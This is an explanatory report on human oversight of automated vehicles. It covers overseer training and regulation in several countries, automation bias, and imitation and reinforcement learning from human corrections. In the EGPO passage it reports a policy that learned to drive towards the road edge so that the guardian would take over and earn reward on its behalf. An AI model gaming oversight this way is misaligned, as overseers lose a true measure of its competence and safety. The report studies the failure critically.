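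Markey also asked for details of any crash, disengagement or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. In its written reply, Aurora did not list any such incidents or say that there had been none. It repeated that its assistants only advise and that the software acts on their suggestions only when it can do so safely.

Crash data cannot show how often remote assistants make mistakes. Motorhead found no remote driver at the controls in any of more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021. This is expected, since Waymo says it does not use remote driving, and it does not show that Waymo's assistants rarely make mistakes. While a remote driver's error can cause a crash that is reported to the regulator, an assistant's error may not appear in the data, as when a car passes a school bus and nobody is hit.

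In a letter asking NHTSA to investigate the companies, Markey (2026) says remote help could be an "important redundancy mechanism", or backup, but warns that it can add new risks without proper oversight. His report's strongest criticism is of Waymo's remote assistants abroad, who make up half of the total and need a local driving licence but not a US one.

Remote assistants overseas are farther from the road, which adds latency, and they may be less familiar with American traffic rules. But the assistant who gave a vehicle in Austin the wrong answer worked in Michigan, so moving the work back to the United States would not have prevented that error.

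## What training do overseers need, and does it make them precise?

Training makes people better at the interventions they practise, at least for a while. There is less evidence that it makes them better at supervising, which mostly means watching a machine and recognising when it is about to go wrong. Most rules for overseers of automated vehicles list what a company must teach, but they do not require either ability to be measured, and they let the company decide how long the course lasts and who passes.

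Even these rules cover only people who oversee vehicles as a job, not ordinary motorists in Level 2 cars.

### The rules for driving

| Role | Qualification | Training | Retesting | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, safety driver | State permit, three years' licence, good driving record | Limits of the system, lessons at the wheel, recovery from hazards | No set interval | Binding |
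| California, remote driver | Same as a safety driver | The system, the remote tools, when to escalate, each assigned task | No set interval | Binding |
| California, remote assistant | Valid driving licence | The system, the remote tools, when to escalate, each type of request | No set interval | Binding |
| Germany, technical supervisor | Engineering degree or technician's diploma, licence for the vehicle class | Manufacturer's course | No set interval | Binding |
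| Germany, supervisor's support staff | Three years' work in transport or the motor trade | Manufacturer's course | Every year, with a practical test | Binding |
| Germany, remote driver | Age 21, three years' licence for the vehicle class | Eleven topics, including latency | "Regular" checks | Binding until 30 November 2030 |
| UK, safety driver in a trial | Licence for the vehicle class | The system under test | No set interval | Guidance |
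| SAE J3018, safety driver of a prototype | Employer decides | Classroom, test track and supervised road driving | Employer decides | Voluntary |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires the same driving record of remote drivers as of safety drivers. For example, both must have no more than one violation point and no drink- or drug-driving conviction in the past ten years. Remote assistants need only a valid licence. The rule does not specify which country must issue it, so it does not resolve Markey's complaint about assistants abroad.

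Remote staff in California may handle only the tasks for which their company has trained and certified them. Answering a question about a school bus's signals would presumably be one of these tasks, although California's rules didn't apply to the wrong answer given in Austin. But the company designs the test, and the state sets no minimum hours or pass mark. Outsiders therefore can't tell from a certificate how often its holder answers wrongly.

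For safety drivers, California also requires instruction that matches the driver's experience to the maturity of the software. This makes sense because unfinished software is likely to fail more often and less predictably. The requirements for remote staff date from April 2026 and are part of a wider revision that also opens the state to heavy automated trucks, as described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

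Germany requires more formal education. Its technical supervisors can approve a driverless vehicle's manoeuvres or deactivate the vehicle, so their work is closer to remote assistance than to remote driving. The ordinance on autonomous vehicles, which Verkehrslexikon reproduces, also requires a supervisor to investigate why a vehicle entered a minimal risk condition before allowing it to continue. An engineering degree could help with that diagnosis, but it is much less relevant to reading the lights on a school bus.

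The ordinance lets supervisors delegate work to support staff, who must take a yearly course ending with a practical test that includes simulated malfunctions. It sets no training interval for the supervisors themselves. Bitkom (2022), a German digital industry association, objected to an earlier requirement that support staff have a technical qualification, arguing that operators of large fleets need to divide the work among people with specific qualifications for each task. The ordinance now accepts three years' relevant experience in place of the technical qualification.

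A separate ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), applies to remote drivers. Their training must cover how to take over and return control, how to compensate for latency, and the motion sickness that screens can cause. The company must check their driving regularly, on real trips or in a simulator, and retrain them when the technology changes.

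The German ordinance does not rely on training alone to deal with latency. It adds the delay of the camera images to the delay of the driver's commands, which gives a round-trip figure. If the total exceeds 0.2 seconds, the control station must calculate and display a lower speed:

adjusted speed = current speed × 0.2 / total latency in seconds

The formula reduces a speed of 50 km/h to 40 km/h when total latency is 0.25 seconds, and to about 33 km/h when it is 0.3 seconds, to keep the distance the car covers during the delay at 2.8 m. A remote driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond adds another 21 m at 50 km/h, so recognising hazards early matters more than a small improvement in the link.

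The UK has not yet set national qualifications for these jobs. Its *Code of Practice: automated vehicle trialling* is guidance. The government plans to bring the main parts of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 into force in the second half of 2027. Under the Act, companies will need a licence to operate vehicles with no responsible person on board.

SAE International's J3018 guidance for testing prototypes recommends that safety drivers progress in stages from the classroom to public roads. The guidance is voluntary unless a regulator or a contract makes it binding.

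### Surgeons, pilots and reactor operators

Other professions differ widely in how closely they tie a qualification to one machine and how often they retest people on it. These are the US requirements:

| Role | To qualify | To stay qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor operator | Written examination and operating test, partly on a simulator; the licence covers a specific plant | Operating test every year, written examination every two years, and at least five 12-hour or seven 8-hour shifts per quarter |
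| Pilot of a small commercial drone | Written knowledge test, no flight test | Online training every two years |
| Robotic surgeon | Medical licence and the hospital's permission, usually after a manufacturer's course, simulator practice and a few supervised operations | Hospital decides, often by setting a minimum number of operations |

A reactor operator who works too few shifts has to complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. None of the driving rules above has an equivalent, so a safety driver could return after months away without any supervised practice.

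Surgeons have no national licence for operating with a robot. *Are current credentialing requirements for robotic surgery adequate to ensure surgeon proficiency?* (Huffman et al., 2021) compared US hospitals' policies and concluded that they generally require too few operations to ensure proficiency.

Experience with a task does not guarantee skill with a machine that performs it differently. In 2008, a surgeon in Washington State removed a patient's prostate in his first unsupervised operation with a da Vinci robot. He had successfully removed 80 to 100 prostates by open surgery but had done only two supervised removals with the robot. The patient was much heavier than the manufacturer advised for a surgeon's early operations with it. The surgeon had to switch to open surgery, and the patient suffered serious complications.

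The state's Supreme Court ruled in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017) that the manufacturer had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon about the robot's risks. The case concerned warnings, so it did not establish that more practice would have prevented the injury.

The pilot whose drone crashed near Nogales in 2006 had 519 hours on an earlier Predator but only 27 on the Predator B, according to the National Transportation Safety Board. The border agency had let him fly the Predator B on condition that an instructor was in the control station. The instructor was in another building when the pilot cut off the fuel by mistake, and the Board included the instructor's absence in the probable cause.

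### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act (2024) divides responsibility for human oversight between the companies that supply high-risk AI systems and the organisations that use them. Article 14 requires suppliers to design a system so that an overseer can understand its limits, override it and stop it safely. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

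Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. It does not set minimum training hours, require an examination or say how often overseers must be retested. Authority matters as much as training, because a well-trained overseer is of little use if their employer punishes them for stopping the machine.

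An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The Act as adopted in 2024 places medical devices, which could include some surgical robots, in the second group.

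Road vehicles are mostly exempt because the Act leaves them to the EU's separate rules for approving vehicles. When the European Commission writes new vehicle rules about AI safety components, it has to take the Act's design requirements into account, including Article 14, but it does not have to consider Article 26. EU vehicle law could therefore require that someone be able to stop a robotaxi without the AI Act requiring that person to be competent. National rules such as Germany's have to set that requirement.

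### Does training improve interventions?

Even a brief introduction helps drivers take over from an automated car. Hergeth, Lorenz and Krems (2017), in *Prior Familiarization With Takeover Requests Affects Drivers' Takeover Performance and Automation Trust*, tested 110 people in a simulated Level 3 car. Some participants had no introduction to takeover requests, while others read about them, practised responding to them, or both. Preparation improved the first takeover more than the second, probably because the unprepared drivers had also gained some practice by then.

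This fits the one-second gain from practice that Zhang and colleagues found. A short practice session could therefore provide much of the benefit, and giving buyers of Level 2 cars no practice is hard to justify. But improvement within one session does not show that drivers will remember what to do months later, in their first real emergency.

Evidence on crashes is less encouraging. *Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes* (Ker, Roberts and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 24 randomised trials of courses for licensed drivers. In the 15 trials that reported crashes, trained drivers had 0.98 times the crash risk of untrained drivers (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.01), so any reduction in crashes was a few percent at most. The courses taught driving, not overseeing automation, but the result is a reason not to assume that a defensive-driving course will make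 a safety driver much safer.

Teaching people where to look may work better for some of them. In *Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training Program for Novice Teen Drivers*, a report for the US road-safety regulator, Thomas, Rilea and colleagues (2016) evaluated a short computer course. The course teaches new drivers to anticipate hazards they cannot yet see, such as a pedestrian behind a parked lorry. Among 5,251 teenagers, it had no significant effect on crashes overall during the following year. Young men who took the course had about 23% fewer crashes than those who did not, but young women showed no such benefit. The result for young men may be due to chance, since it appeared in only one subgroup.

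Surgical training has produced much larger effects in small trials. *Virtual Reality Training Improves Operating Room Performance* (Seymour, Gallagher and colleagues, 2002) reports a trial of 16 trainee surgeons. One group practised on a simulator until they reached the level of experienced surgeons, and the other had only standard training. Each trainee then separated a real patient's gallbladder from the liver with handheld keyhole instruments, and assessors who did not know who had used the simulator counted the errors on video. The simulator group worked 29% faster and made an average of 1.19 errors, compared with 7.38 in the other group.

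In the surgical trial, the simulator group trained until they reached a set standard, however long it took. California and Germany require drivers to take courses but set no common standard of performance at the end. The trial also tested the same movements that trainees had practised, with no robot acting on its own, so it provides no evidence about supervising a robot that does.

Skills with surgical robots can also fade quickly. In *Maintaining robotic surgical skills during periods of robotic inactivity*, Guseila and colleagues (2014) found that newly trained surgeons' skills declined significantly after four weeks without practice. The study was small, but it suggests that someone who rarely intervenes needs to practise more often than once a year.

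Few controlled experiments have studied the training of remote drivers. The closest early evidence comes from William Ferrell's *Remote Manipulation with Transmission Delay* (1965), in which people operated a mechanical arm over a delayed link. They learned to make a small movement, wait to see the result and then move again, which kept them accurate but made them slow. The same method would suit a remote driver in an alley but not in moving traffic.

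### Supervising is a separate skill

An excellent driver can still supervise an automated car badly. Drivers stay in practice by continually making small corrections. Supervisors must pay attention for long periods, understand how the software fails, and decide to intervene before the evidence is complete. As automation improves, they get less practice at both driving and supervising.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports a study in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they seldom did so. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. A safety driver could therefore pass a test of steering alone despite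 no longer following traffic well enough to know when to steer.

One way to train overseers is to let them experience the machine's mistakes. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) asked 24 engineering students to run a simulated industrial plant with software that diagnosed faults. During training, some students saw the software give wrong diagnoses, while others were only told that it could. Those who had seen the mistakes checked later diagnoses more carefully, but they still did not check everything they should have. Seeing the mistakes also did not reliably stop students from following a wrong diagnosis.

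Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that both experts and beginners rely too heavily on automation. They found that simple practice does not cure complacency, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Training may reduce these errors, but a company should not expect it to eliminate them.

Testing for rare errors also takes far more questions than most courses could include. Suppose a remote assistant answers wrongly with probability p, independently each time. The chance of passing a test of n questions without an error is

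(1 − p)ⁿ

An assistant who is wrong 5% of the time has a 36% chance of a perfect score on a 20-question test. To be 95% confident that an assistant's error rate is below 1%, a company would need to see about 300 correct answers in a row. For an error rate below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000.

Companies could collect that many answers during ordinary shifts. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags and recording whether the screener notices. A robotaxi company could send its assistants recorded scenes with known answers, as long as these did not delay real requests. This would measure errors better than an annual examination and would give assistants practice with rare cases such as school buses. It would be harder for safety drivers, since nobody can stage a real emergency on a public road, and drivers in a simulator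 know that a test is coming.

### Who gets the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, argues that the person nearest a failed machine often takes the blame for events they could barely control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the person protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

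Ben Green extends the criticism to laws that require oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared what 41 policies require of people with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people generally cannot perform the oversight these policies assign them. The policies can then do harm by making a faulty system look safe and by shifting responsibility from the organisation that chose it to the employee who watches it.

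Green writes about government decisions, such as whether to release a defendant, but his argument applies at least as strongly to a robot's overseer who has seconds to respond. A certificate could make the problem worse, because after a crash the employer could point out that the overseer had passed the course.

The best argument for certification is that it can also create obligations for the employer. Germany's remote drivers may not control two vehicles at once. Their company must show them their stopping distance and current latency on screen, ensure they take rest periods, and withdraw them if they no longer drive reliably. California requires companies to explain how they will prevent fatigue among remote drivers. If a company breaks such a rule, an injured person or a prosecutor has evidence against the company as well as the overseer.

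Certification also keeps out clearly unsuitable people, and it can direct training at mistakes that have already caused harm. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, one of Elish's examples, also supports this argument. A valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. The operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling, which allowed part of the core to melt. They had been trained to avoid overfilling a tank that now seemed too full.

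Operators at another plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, had misread a stuck valve in much the same way in 1977, but nobody passed the lesson on to the crew at Three Mile Island. The Three Mile Island operators were qualified, and their error came partly from their training. The presidential commission that investigated the accident blamed the training, the instructions and the control room as well as the operators. Regulators then required better simulators and control rooms. Certification was useful once it was combined with learning from accidents and changing the equipment.

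This kind of system costs money, and industry will resist parts of it. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) argues that German law already contains duplicate checks that add work without improving safety. Its complaint is about the approval of vehicles and operating areas, but it could also apply to a requirement that overseers hold a degree, if having one does not predict how well they intervene.

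Certification does not determine who pays for a mistake. In Germany, the company that operates a remotely driven vehicle is liable for accidents even if it is not at fault, according to *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren* by the law firm CMS. The remote driver has the same legal position as a driver in the vehicle, and can avoid civil liability by proving that they were not at fault. The vehicle's insurance must also cover the remote driver. These rules limit what the driver may have to pay, but they do not rule out prosecution.

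In *Remote Driving: Advice to Government* (2023), the Law Commission of England and Wales recommended that remote drivers should not be criminally liable for problems beyond their control, such as a lost connection. This answers part of Elish's objection, but the recommendation is harder to apply when a driver makes a wrong decision with a poor view and too little time, because the driver did have some control.

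Green proposes requiring organisations to prove that oversight works before they rely on it. For remote driving, this would mean measuring how often trained people succeed with the actual equipment, at the permitted speed and with realistic latency. If most of them failed, the company would have to change the job instead of looking for better candidates. Germany requires something similar, but only after driving begins. Each operator must commission independent research into how remote driving affects traffic safety and the remote drivers, and into whether the ordinance's requirements are suitable. The final report is due 36 months after the vehicle's registration.

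## Can a robot learn safely from imprecise corrections?

A robot can learn a good policy from poor corrections if people tend to intervene at the right moments. But until the policy improves, people nearby may have only those corrections to protect them. Engineers can avoid some of that danger by recording interventions and retraining the policy later, away from the road.

### Copying the expert

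The simplest way to train a policy on human driving is behavioural cloning. A person drives while a computer records each state (the situation the sensors measure) and the action the person chose. Engineers then train the policy to predict the action from the state.

A policy trained on recordings of a person driving can match them closely and still fail on the road, because its own actions determine which states come next. If it steers slightly too far left, the car ends up somewhere the person never drove. The recordings contain no example of how to get back, so the next action is likely to be worse.

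Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let ε be the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's in the states the expert visits. If each step costs at most 1, then

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

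A mistake can happen at any of the T steps and spoil up to T steps after it, which is where T² comes from. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the extra cost could reach 10, out of a possible total of 100.

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to reduce this build-up of errors. It works in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recording.
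2. The policy controls the robot and takes it into the states that its own mistakes lead to. In some versions, the expert's action replaces the policy's at random steps, less often in each round.
3. The expert labels every state the robot visited with the action they would have taken there.
4. Engineers add these labels to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the policy that performs best in validation.

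The collection now includes examples of how to recover from the policy's mistakes. After enough rounds, the limit for the best policy becomes

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the lowest error rate any single policy could achieve on the states the robot visited during training. The new quantity, u, is the most one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. With 100 steps, an error rate of 0.1% and a u of 5, the middle term is 0.5.

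A small u means that the expert can quickly recover from the robot's mistakes. Ross and colleagues note that in the worst case u is as large as T, and DAgger's limit is then no better than that of behavioural cloning. A crash is one such case if every step after it counts as a failure, because no expert can undo it. DAgger's guarantee is therefore weakest in tasks where a single mistake can cause irreversible harm.

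### How sharing control spoils the corrections

DAgger puts an unfinished policy in control of a moving robot and relies on a person who may not be in control to provide good labels. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that this can make training less safe and the labels worse. If the policy has full control of a car, the person's steering has no effect, so they can't see whether they have steered too much, and people need that feedback to steer well.

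If control switches at random between the person and the policy, the car follows the person's steering only some of the time, which can feel to them like a delay in the controls. Delay makes people overshoot, as in the crossover model, and people who notice they have lost some control often correct harder. Their labels then reflect how they handle an unresponsive car, which may differ greatly from how they normally drive. Switching can even make the car unstable when the person and the policy could each keep it stable alone.

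HG-DAgger, or human-gated DAgger, lets the person decide when to take and return control. The policy drives until the person judges that the car has entered an unsafe state. The person then takes sole control, steers the car back to safety and returns control to the policy. The computer records labels only during this correction. Engineers add the labels to the collection and retrain the policy as before.

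Kelly and colleagues compared the methods on a car that had to weave between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. Every method started from the same policy, trained by behavioural cloning on 10,000 labels, and then went through five more rounds of about 2,000 labels each. In DAgger's first round, the person had an 85% chance of controlling any given step, and this fell to about 44% by the fifth round. In simulation, DAgger's results became unstable in the later rounds. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag made the person's labels worse, but they did not test this separately.

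They also tried the methods on a real car:

| Method | Collisions | Times the car left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

The published rates imply that the first two policies each drove only about a kilometre, so the small difference between DAgger and HG-DAgger could be due to chance. The obstacles existed only in software, so hitting one harmed nobody. A safety driver monitored the car throughout, while a second person supplied the corrections through a separate steering wheel and pedals. The second person could therefore concentrate on the corrections, whereas a motorist who takes over in traffic also has to keep everyone safe.

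HG-DAgger also uses the timing of takeovers to estimate where the policy is unreliable. The policy consists of several neural networks, and its "doubt" measures how much their outputs disagree. The computer records the doubt at each takeover, and Kelly and colleagues set a threshold at the average of the most recent quarter of these values. In simulation, the policy had about 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started above the threshold as when it started below.

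A robot could use such a threshold to decide when to ask for help, but the threshold's accuracy depends on how well the person times interventions. If doubt rises as a situation gets worse, an overseer who always takes over late will set the threshold too high. Kelly and colleagues found that tripling the threshold made the system classify dangerous parts of the road as safe.

### Why copying a late correction teaches lateness

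The bounds for behavioural cloning and DAgger compare the policy with its expert, who may not drive well, so a policy that perfectly copies an expert who acts late will also act late.

Suppose an overseer takes control of a self-driving car travelling at 30 m/s and always starts braking 40 m before a stationary obstacle. At 7 m/s², the car needs 64 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 18 m/s (66 km/h). HG-DAgger records the braking from 40 m onwards and collects no labels from the approach. The retrained policy therefore learns to brake at 40 m, and more such recordings will make it brake late more consistently.

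Training on the whole log can be worse, because the policy then also learns to copy what the software did in the seconds before the takeover. The driving software that Ren and colleagues retrained plans six seconds ahead, so a training example that starts three seconds before a takeover contains three seconds of the software's mistake followed by three seconds of the driver's correction. A policy that copies this example learns to make the mistake before correcting it.

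DAgger's original labelling could in principle avoid this problem. A person who reviews the recording afterwards can label a state 80 m from the obstacle with "brake", even if nobody braked there. HG-DAgger gives the person a more natural task but loses these labels for earlier states.

Copying an unneeded correction causes a different error. If a nervous driver brakes when the software was about to pass a parked van safely, the policy learns to stop behind parked vans.

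### Learning from the decision to intervene

Luo and colleagues' method, RLIF, treats an intervention mainly as a penalty. The policy controls the robot while a person watches. When the person intervenes, the computer gives the step just before the intervention a reward of −1. Every other step gets 0. The person may control the robot for a few steps before handing it back, and those steps are stored with the rest of the data. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the policy to maximize reward, which means avoiding interventions.

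The penalty also affects earlier choices, because reinforcement learning takes future rewards into account. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor, γ. If γ is 0.99 and the robot chooses ten actions a second, an action that is certain to lead to an intervention three seconds (30 steps) later has a value of −0.99³⁰, or about −0.74. If no action in those three seconds can prevent the intervention, the policy can improve only by choosing differently before then, so a late correction can still teach the robot to respond earlier.

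However, the penalty does not specify a better action, so the policy has to find one by trying alternatives, some of which may be dangerous. A missed intervention also carries no penalty, so even the steps before a crash get a reward of 0 unless engineers add a penalty.

Luo and colleagues distinguish between how well a person acts and how well they judge the robot. A person may recognise a bad approach to a parking space without being able to park well themselves. In the theory, the expert policy represents the person's own actions, and the reference policy represents the standard by which they judge the robot. Let V\* be the value of the best possible policy, meaning the total discounted reward it can expect on the real task. Let V_exp and V_ref be the values of the expert and reference policies. The learned policy's shortfall is the amount by which its value falls below V\*:

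RLIF: shortfall ≤ min(V\* − V_ref, V\* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ)

DAgger: shortfall ≤ (V\* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ)

Here δ is how much worse the robot's action must be, by the person's standard, before they are likely to intervene. For DAgger, ε is how often the learned policy's action differs from the expert's. For RLIF, ε is the larger of that rate and the corresponding rate for the reference policy.

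Suppose γ = 0.99, δ = 1 and ε = 0.05 for both methods, so that the last term is 0.05/0.01 = 5. Let the best policy be worth 90, the reference policy 85 and the expert policy 50. RLIF's policy could then fall short of the best by at most 5 + 5 = 10, and DAgger's by at most 40 + 5 = 45. RLIF would therefore guarantee a policy worth at least 80, compared with 45 for DAgger.

This example shows how the formulas work, but it overstates what Luo and colleagues proved. Their proof assumes that the person would not intervene against their own actions. Taken literally, one line of the proof also requires V_ref and V_exp each to lie within δε/(1 − γ) of the learned policy's value. In the example, they could then be at most 10 apart, but they are 35 apart. The theorem therefore only weakly supports learning from someone who judges well but acts badly, and the experiments provide better evidence.

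### The timing has to carry information

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF in simulation with software experts of different skill levels. In the pen task, a robotic hand has to turn a pen to a target position, and the score is the success rate. In the walking task, a two-legged robot has to walk forward, and a score of 100 matches a good reference policy.

| Task and expert's level | RLIF, interventions based on judgement | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger | Behavioural cloning, no interventions |
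|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, about 90% | 88.5 | 42.9 | 73.5 | 54.1 |
| Pen, about 10% | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 | 54.1 |
| Walking, about 110% | 109.0 | 106.5 | 53.6 | 44.5 |
| Walking, about 20% | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 | 44.5 |

With the 10% expert on the pen task, RLIF produced a policy that succeeded far more often than the expert did. HG-DAgger scored 28.5 with the same expert, well below the 54.1 that behavioural cloning scored without any interventions. Copying poor corrections can therefore be worse than having none. RLIF's advantage over behavioural cloning is less certain in this case, because its score varied by about 18 points either way.

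RLIF also did badly on the pen task when the 10% expert intervened at random. The expert was as skilled as before, but the timing of its interventions no longer indicated when the robot had made a mistake.

Luo and colleagues also varied the quality of the judgement by keeping the 20% walking expert and changing the standard it used to decide when to intervene. The final score fell from 102.9 with the best standard to 66.8 with a middling one and 33.6 with a poor one. So a correction can be clumsy as long as its timing carries information about the robot's mistakes.

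The gap between the methods is smaller when the expert is good, and copying corrections can work well if good ones are plentiful. When the best walking expert controlled the robot for about 85% of the steps, at random times, HG-DAgger, which copies the corrections, scored 112.7, slightly more than RLIF's 109.0.

Unlike people, the simulated experts had no reaction time. At each step, the software compared the robot's action with its own and, if its own was clearly better, intervened with a probability of 95%. These tests therefore show that RLIF can cope with corrections that are wrong in direction or size, but they provide little evidence about late ones. A human supplied the interventions in the peg and cloth tasks, but a one-second delay in those tasks could not injure anyone.

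Motorists' takeovers may carry less information, since many are matters of route or preference, and RLIF would penalise safe driving each time.

### A good final policy does not make training safe

RLIF's theorem limits how far the final policy can fall short, but not how many accidents can happen during training. In the pen task, an expert that succeeds only 10% of the time has to rescue the robot during training, but a dropped pen does no harm. In a car, someone with so little skill would be the only protection for pedestrians while the policy was still making mistakes.

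In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) studied safety during training in a driving simulator. In their method, EGPO, a software expert checks each action that the learning policy proposes. If the expert would be very unlikely to choose that action, it substitutes one of its own before the car carries it out. The policy earns reward for progress along the route and has to keep the number of interventions low.

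Their theorem ties the danger during training to the expert's own safety:

expected failures during training ≤ p/(1 − γ) × (1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ))

The number of failures is discounted, so later failures count for less. The most important quantity is p, an upper limit on the chance that the expert takes an unsafe action at any given step. The guardian's strictness is set by η: it allows an action only if the expert gives that action a probability density of at least η. K is the size of the largest set of actions the guardian allows in any state, and it shrinks as η rises.

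The limit is proportional to p, so it doubles if the expert is twice as likely to act unsafely. With invented values of 0.0001 for p, 0.99 for γ, 0.5 for η and 1 for K, the limit is 0.01 × (1 + 2 + 99), or about 1.02. If the expert did all the driving, the limit would be 0.01. So even with a fairly safe guardian, the guarantee during training is about 100 times weaker than for the expert alone. Actual training may be much safer than this limit, and in the main experiments the guardian kept the number of collisions close to zero.

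The theorem is hard to apply to human overseers because p has to be small in every state, including those where it is already too late to avoid a crash. The software guardian also checks each action before it takes effect, which a person can't do.

Peng and colleagues repeated the training with weaker experts, which completed 60% and 30% of test routes, compared with 86% for their main expert. Training was more dangerous with the weaker experts, and the final policies earned less reward. Peng and colleagues suspect that an immature expert intervenes chaotically, which confuses the learning policy. This is consistent with the RLIF results. In EGPO, the same expert decides when to intervene and what to do, so a weaker expert worsens both the timing and the corrections.

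In a small trial on one simulated map, a person replaced the software guardian. Peng and colleagues compared the result with a reinforcement-learning method that tries to limit collisions without an overseer. The simulator adds 1 to the "cost" for each collision with a vehicle or obstacle.

| | EGPO with a human overseer | Reinforcement learning without an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 15,000 | 185,000 |
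| Total cost during training | 6.14 | 452.5 |
| Success rate after training | 90% | 94% |

The two methods had similar final success rates, but the one without an overseer accumulated the equivalent of more than 450 collisions during training, about 74 times as many as the supervised one. It needed about 12 times as many steps, and its rate per step was about six times as high. Even the supervised method's total, equivalent to about six collisions, would be unacceptable on a public road.

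Safe training can also produce a useless policy. When Peng and colleagues removed the limit on interventions, the policy learned to drive towards the edge of the road, because the guardian would take over and earn the reward on its behalf. Without the guardian, the policy completed none of the test routes. Engineers therefore have to measure safety during training separately from the finished policy's performance.

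### Learning from takeovers that have already happened

Engineers can avoid running an unfinished policy on the road by training it offline on takeovers that drivers have already made. Training offline also gives them time to adjust the corrections before the policy learns from them.

Schwager and colleagues adjusted for imprecise driver corrections in a Porsche system that controls a car's speed using map data. They assumed that drivers react late and then overreact. Their algorithm therefore stretches each pedal intervention backwards along the road by half its length, up to three seconds of driving. If a driver brakes between the 100 m and 160 m points, the adjusted braking starts at 70 m. The algorithm then averages the result with the system's original speed. If the driver slowed to 60 km/h where the system had chosen 80 km/h, the new target would be about 70 km/h.

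In a simulator test with 43 participants, drivers were more satisfied with the adapted system and intervened less often. Most errors in such a system affect only comfort, and a driver who still dislikes the speed can press the pedal again on the next trip. The algorithm also shifts interventions less near sharp bends, where a wrong speed could be dangerous.

Ren and colleagues applied a similar idea to steering and braking in city traffic. The supervised cars in their study saved the 30 seconds before and after each takeover. They had 11,162 takeover segments after removing incomplete recordings.

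The researchers first moved the drivers' corrections earlier. For a given moment shortly before a takeover, the computer takes the path the car followed starting 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds later and shifts it to start at the car's position at that moment. With the longest shift, a swerve that began 10 seconds into the recording begins at 7.5 seconds, which is 37.5 m sooner for a car travelling at 15 m/s. The computer rejects a shifted path if its starting speed differs from the car's by more than 5 m/s or its starting direction by more than 30°.

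Starting a correction earlier can make it worse. The road and the obstacles stay where they were, so a turn that was right in one place may take the car over a kerb if it begins sooner. Ren and colleagues show examples at a night-time right turn and on a sharply curved ramp. The takeover may also have been unnecessary. They therefore added the software's own 32 planned paths, and three randomly altered versions of each, to the recorded path and the five shifted ones, which gave 134 candidates for each moment.

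A separate neural network then scores the candidates. For normal driving and driving after a takeover, it learns to give the highest score to the candidate closest to the path the car took. For the six seconds before a takeover, it also learns to lower the score of the recorded path relative to the alternatives, because that path led to an intervention. This training doesn't require anyone to label which alternative would have been correct.

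Ren and colleagues replaced a recorded path only in those six seconds, and only if the best candidate beat it by a set margin. This changed about 34% of the training examples in that period. Removing both restrictions raised the share to about 78%, but the retrained software did slightly worse. Finally, they retrained only the parts of the driving software that plan a path and choose between plans.

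They tested the resulting software in scenes reconstructed from other takeover recordings. The simulator generated new camera and lidar data as the car moved away from its recorded path. A run succeeded if the software produced valid plans and the car did not hit a road user, an obstacle or a kerb.

| Software | All 587 scenes | Another vehicle cuts in | Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | Unprotected left turn |
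|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.87% | 86.94% | 40.82% | 42.55% |
| Retrained by direct imitation | 75.30% | 84.90% | 38.78% | 63.83% |
| Retrained on adjusted corrections | 81.60% | 92.65% | 51.02% | 72.34% |

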